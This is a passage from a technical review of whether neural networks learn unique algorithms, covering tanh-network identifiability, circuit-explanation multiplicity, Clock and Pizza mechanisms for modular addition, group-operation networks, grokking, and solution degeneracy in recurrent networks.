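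Two trained networks would almost never compute the same function on this test set, but they would agree on all but about 235 of the 10,000 images. Their error rates would be even closer, usually within about 0.1 percentage points of the average. So output agreement can be very high even when the exact function is far from unique. Claims that learners agree should therefore give the share of inputs on which they do.

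The close match between SGD and random sampling also weakens as the test set grows. Random sampling had a slightly lower average error than SGD, 1.61%, which in this example means missing each hard image 32.2% of the time. It would then produce the error-free labelling of 100 images about 1.5 times as often as SGD, and that of 10,000 images about $10^{18}$ times as often. Two methods that agree to within a factor of ten on a small test set can therefore differ enormously on a large one, even if their error rates on individual images stay the same.

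All of this relies on independence, which Mingard and colleagues checked for the more probable labellings of 100 images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a much larger test, with 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10. Of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2%. Larger groups of images could still be dependent. For example, if *a* and *b* are fair coin tosses, any two of *a*, *b* and their XOR are independent, but the three together have four possible outcomes instead of eight. Dependence of this kind would lower the count.

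The count could also be much lower on some tasks. If every group of 100 images were as predictable as the Fashion-MNIST group that one convolutional network labelled identically in over 99% of runs, more than a third of all runs would agree on all 10,000 images. A single group with several borderline images would make that estimate too high. When a task has exact answers and networks learn it perfectly, every run labels the whole test set the same way. The objection based on extrapolation then doesn't apply, but the networks could still have learned more than one algorithm.

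### When a function determines the weights

A function's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the algorithms that compute it. Suppose two algorithms compute the function $f$. If 90% of the random draws that compute $f$ use one algorithm and 90% of the trained networks that compute it use the other, $P_B(f\mid S)$ and $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$ can still be equal, so comparing them would not show that the two methods favor different algorithms.

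This would not matter if each function had only one implementation. For one simple kind of network, that is nearly true. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a minimal network with one middle layer of tanh units determines its weights, apart from two trivial changes. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, writes such a network, with one input and $h$ middle units, as

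$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

A network is minimal if no network with fewer middle units computes the same function. By the theorem, two minimal networks compute the same function on all inputs only if reordering units and flipping signs can turn one into the other. To flip a unit's sign, we multiply its $a$, $b$ and $c$ by −1, which leaves the output unchanged because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. A minimal network with ten units has about 3.7 billion equivalent parameter settings, but they all describe the same ten units. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) notes that Sussmann proved the conditions behind this result for networks with any number of inputs and one output.

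This uniqueness fails when the network has more units than it needs. The function $\tanh(x)$ needs only one unit, and a network with one unit can compute it in just two ways, with $a = b = 1$ or $a = b = -1$ and the other values at zero. A network with two units can compute it in infinitely many ways, including those below, where each unit's values are in the order $(a, b, c)$.

| What the second unit does | First unit | Second unit | Constant $d$ |
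|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, because the output ignores it | (1, 1, 0) | (0, any, any) | 0 |
| part of the first unit's work | ($s$, 1, 0) | (1 − $s$, 1, 0) | 0 |
| adds a fixed amount, which $d$ cancels | (1, 1, 0) | ($a$, 0, $c$) | $-a\tanh(c)$ |

We can even move the computation from one unit to the other without changing the output at any point. The second unit starts at (0, 0, 0). We first raise its incoming weight $b$ to 1. Then we lower the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 while raising the second's from 0 to 1. Finally, we lower the first unit's incoming weight to 0. Farrugia-Roberts proves that whenever a network has a spare unit, a path of straight segments like this joins any two parameter settings that compute its function. If at least half the units are spare, seven segments are always enough.

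Settings with exactly spare units occupy zero volume, so a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never hits one. This might seem to rescue uniqueness for random networks, but it does so only if we require two functions to be exactly the same. Consider two networks with one unit each:

$$100\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{100}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}000\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{1{,}000}\right).$$

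The two networks' weights differ by a factor of ten, and both networks are minimal, so by Sussmann's theorem they compute different functions. Yet their outputs differ by at most 0.00004 for inputs between −1 and 1. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that if networks of a fixed size approach the function of a minimal network of that size, their weights approach the minimal network's weights, up to reordering and sign flips. But this example shows that the functions may have to be extremely close before the weights are close.

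*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves a version of the uniqueness theorem for tanh networks with several layers, under conditions that typical weights satisfy. One condition is that no two units in the same layer have biases with the same absolute value. As *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains, the proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points. The pattern of these points encodes the network's depth, layout and weights.

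If two typical tanh networks had exactly the same outputs on every real-valued input, they would have the same number of layers and essentially the same weights. Researchers never have such complete data, and in the sampling experiments they recorded only whether the output for each of 100 images was positive. Networks that agree on those 100 results can differ greatly in their weights, and two training runs will practically never produce networks with exactly the same outputs on every input.

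### Many explanations of a single network

Even with all of a network's weights, researchers may not be able to identify a single algorithm that it uses. The small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied fitted two procedures in 159 ways. They also ran a search that started from parts of the network instead of from procedures.

They ran each of the network's subnetworks, called circuits, with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each of the 85 as a series of logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

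This ambiguity arises partly because a unit's activation can take more than two values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. In network A, which computes XOR by counting, $h_1$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The unit is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. The AND reading fails here because $h_2$ is also "on" only for 11, so the next step could not distinguish 01 from 00. In a larger network, more than one reading can be consistent with the network's output.

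Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two inputs and two middle layers of equal width. As the width of those layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match procedures to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts for the larger networks are underestimates, because there were too many circuits to test them all.

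Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that a more demanding task constrains its solutions more, but more than one explanation remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so these numbers don't mean that a small network runs 45,543 different algorithms. Every explanation also concerns one set of weights whose computation is completely known. The ambiguity is in how to summarise that computation, so stricter rules for explanations might remove some of it. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest requiring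 an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those in the parts it leaves out.

They also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions in different terms. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But someone who claims that the task forced one algorithm can't use this defence, because that claim is about uniqueness.

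### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks with the same architecture and practically the same outputs, but different internal workings. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output across the whole grid. Each middle unit also has an activation for every pixel, so one can view its activations as a picture too.

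The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and wiring of the networks that generated them. Users had no fixed target and could pick whatever looked interesting. One result was a nearly symmetrical skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used SGD to train the same layered architecture from new random weights to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

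The evolved network contains only 24 distinct internal patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular, and symmetry seems to appear only at the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured and entangled, meaning the network builds related parts of the picture separately and mixes unrelated ones. They call the evolved network's organisation unified and factored.

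Changing single weights made the difference visible in the output. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull appear to wink. In the trained network, changing any weight merely distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose the best examples from each network and also published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains the same orderly features as the evolved one, but spread across combinations of units. They looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures and when they trained ordinary ReLU networks.

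This is strong evidence that outputs and architecture together don't determine a network's internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about why the two networks differ. The evolved network came from a long line of networks that produced other pictures, while the SGD network was trained on a single target, and nothing in its training favoured reusing one half of the skull for the other. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of using SGD might produce more orderly networks, and that evolution towards a single target might produce disorderly ones. They also judged the organisation largely by eye.

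The experiment also does not include random sampling. Orderly solutions like the evolved one may occupy so little of the parameter space that SGD and random sampling would both find disorderly ones. The two methods would then agree because disorderly solutions are so common, even though the task also permits an orderly one.

Kumar and colleagues believe that large language models may have the same problem. They report that GPT-3, an early large model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different algorithms for the two sums. That is possible, but a single adding procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers could make the same mistake. As with the skull, outputs alone can't show which explanation is right.

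### Agreement at a more abstract level

A defender of uniqueness can reply that networks which look different may follow the same abstract procedure and differ only in implementation. This reply works for tanh networks with one middle layer. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes spare units, merges duplicates, and puts the remaining units in a standard order with standard signs. Two networks compute the same function on all inputs exactly when this algorithm reduces them to the same weights, so the variation that spare units introduced was superficial.

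The reply also applies to some of the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues found. If two circuits carry out the same steps with different units, we can describe those steps without mentioning the units. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) raises a similar point as the strongest objection to its own design: circuit-search methods may just be sampling from a set of circuits that all behave identically, so getting a different circuit each time need not mean that the explanations differ in any important way.

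The reply does not work for networks A and B. It needs a description that not every possible network with the same outputs would satisfy. Both networks "output 1 if exactly one input is 1", but that only restates the function. Any more detailed description has to mention either a count or two separate detectors.

The way to test such a description is to intervene on both networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes representations that give the same outputs from the smaller class that also respond alike to interventions. Two networks share an abstract procedure in a useful sense if their representations are in that smaller class for every step of the procedure, provided that researchers limit the translations they allow. Sun and Toneva offer a way to detect a shared procedure without first working out what it is.

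By this standard, the two skull networks don't share a procedure that uses one pattern for both halves of the face. They share only coarser descriptions, such as "compute a colour from a position", which also fit networks that draw something else. This difference doesn't affect the finished picture, but it can affect what happens when someone changes the network. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used pairs of networks like these to study how networks lose old abilities when they learn something new, and found that the orderly ones were more resistant to this loss. The two networks are therefore not equivalent for predicting the results of further training.

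## Do networks trained on modular addition and group operations learn the same algorithm?

Networks that learn modular addition are among the trained networks whose internal workings are best understood. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. All networks that learn it fully give the same answers, so they can differ only in how they compute them.

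### The Fourier method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learned. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then combines these lists through attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for $p = 113$.

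The network soon fitted its training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on these rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In these experiments it happened only with regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step.

The trained network adds $a$ and $b$ in three steps. Write $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency.

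1. The embeddings supply $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. This places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face.
2. The attention and middle layers multiply these values to get the angle of the sum, using $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching rule for the sine.
3. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

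With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their scores with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong answer gets 2.59, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one frequency's circle is far from it on another.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and tested whether the network depended on them. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

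### Multiplying or averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues found a second procedure, which they describe in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the Fourier method the Clock and the new procedure the Pizza. It appeared in a transformer with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight. Such a network adds the two embeddings before it does anything nonlinear, so it can't multiply the cosines and sines directly. Half the sum of the embeddings is the midpoint between two points on the circle, and by the standard rules for adding cosines and sines it equals

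$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The second factor has half the angle of the sum. The first can be negative, which flips the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which line a midpoint is on. ReLUs can do this because two of them together compute an absolute value, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. This doubles the angle and removes the sign, and the score for answer $c$ becomes approximately

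$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

For example, with $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the pairs (24, 25) and (10, 39), which both add up to 49, have midpoints (−0.860, 0.507) and (−0.023, 0.014). Both midpoints lie on the same line, but the second is so close to the centre that a small error could move it to another line. The table gives the score of the right answer under each formula.

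| Pair | Clock, any $k$ | Pizza, $k = 1$ | Pizza, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 25) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| (10, 39) | 1 | 0.027 | 0.999 |

For (10, 39) and $k = 1$, the right answer scores only 0.00015 higher than the best wrong one in the Pizza, compared with 0.0057 in the Clock. This weakness disappears at $k = 2$, where the two inputs are next to each other on the circle. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, both to compensate for pairs that are weak at one frequency and to separate neighbouring answers.

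Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles from the embeddings. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at particular differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, it got 91.4% right and a network with ordinary attention got every pair right. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores at each frequency, and the Clock formula about 75%.

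### Attention and width

To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention usually learned the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention usually learned the Clock. The change between them was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it came at a higher share of ordinary attention. They suggest that extra width strengthens the other layers but not attention, whose weights are still single numbers. At a width of 1,024, they eventually found a Pizza network even with fully ordinary attention.

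These networks all learned the same task with the same optimiser, so at this level of detail the architecture helped determine the algorithm.

Networks may also learn other procedures. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had cleanly circular embeddings, and among deeper networks the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. However, the test for circularity requires each main direction in the embeddings to contain a single frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail it but could still use waves. These figures therefore don't show how many networks use a different method.

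### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both procedures are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. We can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combine the two remainders to get the sum modulo 91.

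A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a wave can produce a similar grouping. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 1/59 of a turn around the circle, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. A unit with that frequency therefore responds almost equally to 0, 7, 14 and 52. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. An exact coset here contains all the numbers with the same remainder. Each unit narrows the answer to one of these approximate groups, and units with other frequencies narrow it further until one answer stands out.

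Their theorem gives the number of frequencies this takes. Suppose we choose $m$ frequencies at random and add their Clock scores. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a 10% lead with 90% probability, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 5{,}900$. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But the formula leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't guarantee that a Pizza network can manage with so few.

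McCracken and colleagues also trained transformers and fully connected networks with one to four layers. In most training settings, replacing the first layer's units with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

This is good evidence that many networks share a general method. The method rules out a memorised table of answers, and it correctly predicts how the number of frequencies grows. But it doesn't specify how a network gets from $a$ and $b$ to the group that contains their sum, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. If we delete all but one circle, only the Pizza network's accuracy depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. McCracken and colleagues compare such differences to writing one search algorithm with different data structures. Whether the task has one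 solution or two depends on whether getting from $a$ and $b$ to that group counts as part of the algorithm.

An overlapping group of researchers later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A typical first-layer unit receives $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\psi)$ as its input. If the offsets $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal, this becomes

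$$2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right),$$

which contains the Pizza's factor. They found nearly equal offsets with both kinds of attention, including in a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The offsets differed in fully connected networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. For those networks the unit inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, while the Pizza's form a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as one family because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

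In the paper's own measurements, the transformers are similar but not identical. On a measure of where units respond most strongly, transformers with the two kinds of attention were 0.034 apart, compared with 0.289 between fully connected networks with added embeddings and those with side-by-side embeddings. On a measure from *The Clock and the Pizza*, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each input, the two kinds of transformer were 0.775 apart. All these differences were statistically significant. The first measure covers the first layer, and the second covers the whole network. A network could start by averaging and remove much of the dependence on $a-b$ later, so the first-layer evidence is not enough to show that the complete procedures are the same.

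Waves appear in very different networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a Fourier multiplication algorithm in a network that reads its inputs one at a time, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) found wave-shaped weights with a different training method. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), many studies of modular addition have found the same circular arrangement. But the exact shape of the waves can vary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a combination of the two all reach perfect accuracy as their width grows.

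### Changing the learning rule

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule while keeping the task and architecture fixed. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 units to add modulo 31. The learning rules included Adam, eight other optimisers, and a method that replaces the usual gradient with signals from a feedback controller. The network grokked under all of these rules and learned the same Fourier algorithm each time. It never learned the Pizza algorithm, which fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results, because this network also receives its inputs side by side.

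The learning rules did change how many units carried out the algorithm. Sager and colleagues measured the total weight $a_j$ going out of each unit $j$ and calculated the effective number of units as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

This is 256 if all units contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. Training with Adam gave about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every unit received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

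The spread-out version also lost less accuracy than the concentrated one when random units were deleted. The concentrated version learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out one and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch, largely because it had nearly unused units available for the new task. So even if the algorithm is the same, knowing it is not enough to predict how a network will respond to damage or further training.

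Some learning rules never reached the algorithm, including sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, and feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random weights. Both fitted the training pairs but got almost none of the other pairs right after 15,000 epochs. Search independence therefore fails on this task, at least for training runs of that length. Sager and colleagues did not test random sampling.

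### What the margin theorem assumes

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that one kind of network must use waves to maximize its smallest margin over all input pairs, for weights of a given size.

The network has one middle layer, no bias terms, and units that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Its score for answer $c$ is

$$\sum_i \big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c),$$

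where $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights of unit $i$, one for each number from 0 to $p-1$. The modulus $p$ is an odd prime, and the layer must be wide enough. To measure the size of the weights, they take the length of each unit's full list of weights, cube these lengths, add them, and take the cube root. They call this the $L_{2,3}$ norm.

Under these conditions, every active unit in a maximum-margin network has weights that form cosine waves of a single frequency, and the network uses all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. Squaring the input to such a unit gives $(\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi))^2$, which contains the product $2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\psi)$, the multiplication that the Clock needs for addition. Multiplying the square by $\cos(wc+\phi+\psi)$ and averaging over many offsets $\phi$ and $\psi$ leaves only $\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

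The choice of norm matters because a unit's output grows with the cube of its weights. Eight units with weights half as large can together produce the same output as one full-size unit. The $L_{2,3}$ norm is the same in both cases, because 8 × (½)³ = 1. Ordinary weight decay favours using fewer units because it penalises the sum of squares, which is twice as large for the eight units: 8 × (½)² = 2.

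The theorem proves more than the symmetry argument for Fourier features because it derives the waves from a stated preference among solutions. But it doesn't cover ReLU networks or transformers, and it doesn't guarantee that training finds the maximum-margin solution. McCracken and colleagues found that fully connected networks with one middle layer and no trainable embeddings do learn roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduced this to a handful, and they don't know why.

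### Representations or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of combining two elements of a group. Another is combining two reorderings of five objects, where the network must find the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. There are 120 reorderings, and the result usually depends on which of the two we apply first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for every finite group. It uses a representation $\rho$, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

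$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ then changes nothing. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier method is a special case.

For five objects, the standard representation scores each possible answer $c$ by the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4 and the best wrong one scores 2. The sign representation scores 1 if $abc^{-1}$ amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong one gets 2. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used these two representations, which together explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores.

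Networks trained from different random initializations used different representations and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence that networks share general principles (weak universality) rather than the same features and circuits (strong universality).

With a prime modulus, some of this variation is unavoidable. If we multiply every number by 2, correct sums remain correct, but each frequency becomes a different one. Random starting weights are drawn the same way for every number. So on average over random training sets, a network with $p = 113$ is as likely to use frequency 14 as any of the other 55, whether we find it by gradient descent or by guess and check. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies, and the task doesn't favor one choice over a relabelled version of it. The variation among networks trained on reorderings of five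 objects is more informative, because no relabelling of the reorderings turns the sign representation into the standard one.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained to combine reorderings and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. For example, the reorderings that send object 5 to position 2 form a coset. If $b$ sends object 5 to position 3, and $a$ sends whatever is in position 3 to position 2, then the combined reordering is in that coset. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined reordering. McCracken and colleagues take this result to refute the claim that networks generally use representations.

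The two descriptions are hard to tell apart from a network's scores. Suppose a network gives each possible answer $c$ one point for every object that $c$ sends to the same position as $ab$ does. This is a coset method and uses no matrices, but the score it produces is the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which equals the standard representation's score plus 1. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which is highest, so the two methods always choose the same answer.

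Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that units use the representation matrices only along certain directions, and that the group's elements permute these directions. In the standard representation, we can choose five directions, one for each object. A reordering that sends object 5 to position 2 then sends the fifth direction to the second, so the matrices carry the same information as the cosets.

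They tested this explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. For reorderings of five objects, the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking them was about three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a close statistical fit, since it fails if the explanation leaves out something important. But the guarantee fell short of 95% for more than half of the networks, so the proofs don't show that all of them use the same algorithm.

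### Grokking and volume

Grokking networks first find a solution that memorises and later one that generalises, so they are a useful test of the volume hypothesis. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues estimated the volumes of both kinds of solution in transformers trained on arithmetic. They used a variant of the Wang–Landau method to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

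Zhang and colleagues found no bottleneck between memorising and generalising, contrary to a theory that compares grokking to water freezing. That theory predicts that networks between the two states would occupy much less volume than those at either end, which would delay training. Zhang and colleagues instead compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, and generalisation to the glass slowly settling into a more stable state. They also report that typical networks with low training loss generalised far better than those that had only memorised. This high-entropy advantage was much larger than the one Yang and colleagues had found on other tasks.

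An experimental optimiser based on their sampling method removed the delay. It needed no limit on weight size and found generalising networks with large weights. This is evidence against the theory that networks grok only because their weights shrink to a suitable size.

If generalising networks also dominate under the prior $P(f)$, the first network that guess and check finds to fit the training pairs would usually generalise. Gradient descent instead memorises the training pairs, and in Nanda and colleagues' experiments it never generalised without regularisation. If training stopped at the first perfect fit, as it did in most of Mingard and colleagues' runs, it would almost always end at a memorising network, so the close match they found between gradient descent and random sampling on images would probably not hold here.

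Each of these volumes combines all the algorithms that reach a given level of accuracy. No published study appears to have counted how often different algorithms occur under both SGD and random sampling. Random guessing can't provide the count directly. With $p = 59$ and 80% of the pairs used for training, a network that guessed each answer independently would fit all the training pairs about once in $10^{4{,}932}$ draws. With $p = 3$ there are only nine pairs, and such a network would get them all right once in 19,683 draws, but at that size a single frequency is enough and the Pizza algorithm has no very weak pairs.

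A more practical experiment would be to save generalising networks from a volume simulation and measure how strongly their scores depend on $a-b$. If the Clock and the Pizza appeared in the same proportions as in trained networks of the same architecture, the optimiser would probably have little influence on which one a network learns. Different proportions would mean that the optimiser partly determines the algorithm.

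## Do harder tasks and larger networks lead to more similar solutions?

Modular addition is unusual because it has exact answers and a symmetry from which one can derive waves. For most tasks, the main reason to expect similar solutions is the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But those few could still differ widely, so researchers have to train many networks on the same task and measure how much their solutions vary.

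### Fifty networks for each setting

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with 3,400 recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of activations, called its state, from each step to the next. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, the new state is

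$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).$$

They trained 50 networks from different random starts for each setting and stopped when all of them had reached a similarly low loss. The four tasks come from neuroscience:

- flip-flop: remember whether the last signal on each of several channels was +1 or −1
- delayed discrimination: report which of two pulses was larger, after a delay between them
- sine wave generation: produce a wave of a given frequency
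- path integration: keep track of a position from speed and direction alone

Solution degeneracy is the variation among networks that solve a task equally well. Huang and colleagues measured it separately for behaviour, dynamics and weights.

To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences about twice as long as those in training and took the standard deviation of the losses. This measure can miss differences, since two networks with the same loss may fail on different sequences.

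For dynamics, they fitted a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between two networks is then

$$\min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. It is zero if both networks' states change by the same rule in different coordinates. When they split the activity of a single network in two and compared the halves, the distances were on average about a tenth of those between networks.

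To compare weights, they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance between their recurrent weights $W_h$.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | more similar | less similar | more similar |
| stronger feature learning | more similar | less similar | less similar |
| wider network | more similar | more similar | more similar |
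| penalty for complex weights | more similar | more similar | more similar |

### When dynamics converge and weights diverge

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay between pulses, or requiring the size of the difference as well as its sign. A network that handles three channels can also handle two, so adding channels fits Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task. The networks' dynamics became more similar on all four tasks, which is good evidence for the contravariance principle outside algebra. A separate test of predicting a chaotic system gave the same result.

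The weights became less similar, and Huang and colleagues suggest that feature learning partly explains this. A network can sometimes solve an easy task with its initial random features, barely changing its inner weights. A harder task forces it to build new features, so its weights move further from their random starting values and can end up further from those of other trained networks.

They tested this by varying the strength of feature learning directly while keeping the task fixed. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more similar and the weights less similar, as expected, but it also made behaviour on longer sequences less similar. On three of the tasks, the average loss on these longer sequences also rose, so the networks may have fitted the training sequences too closely. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can therefore behave quite differently on unfamiliar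 ones.

The weight measure also counts some differences that don't affect what a network computes. Reordering a tanh network's units or flipping their signs leaves its function unchanged, but the measure corrects only for reordering. It can therefore place two equivalent networks far apart, and the distance grows with the size of their weights. Some of the divergence on harder tasks could come from larger weights alone.

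Making networks wider usually weakens feature learning, which makes their dynamics less similar. Wider networks reliably became more similar only when Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant. Penalties that push weights towards zero or towards a low-rank matrix also increased similarity on all three measures.

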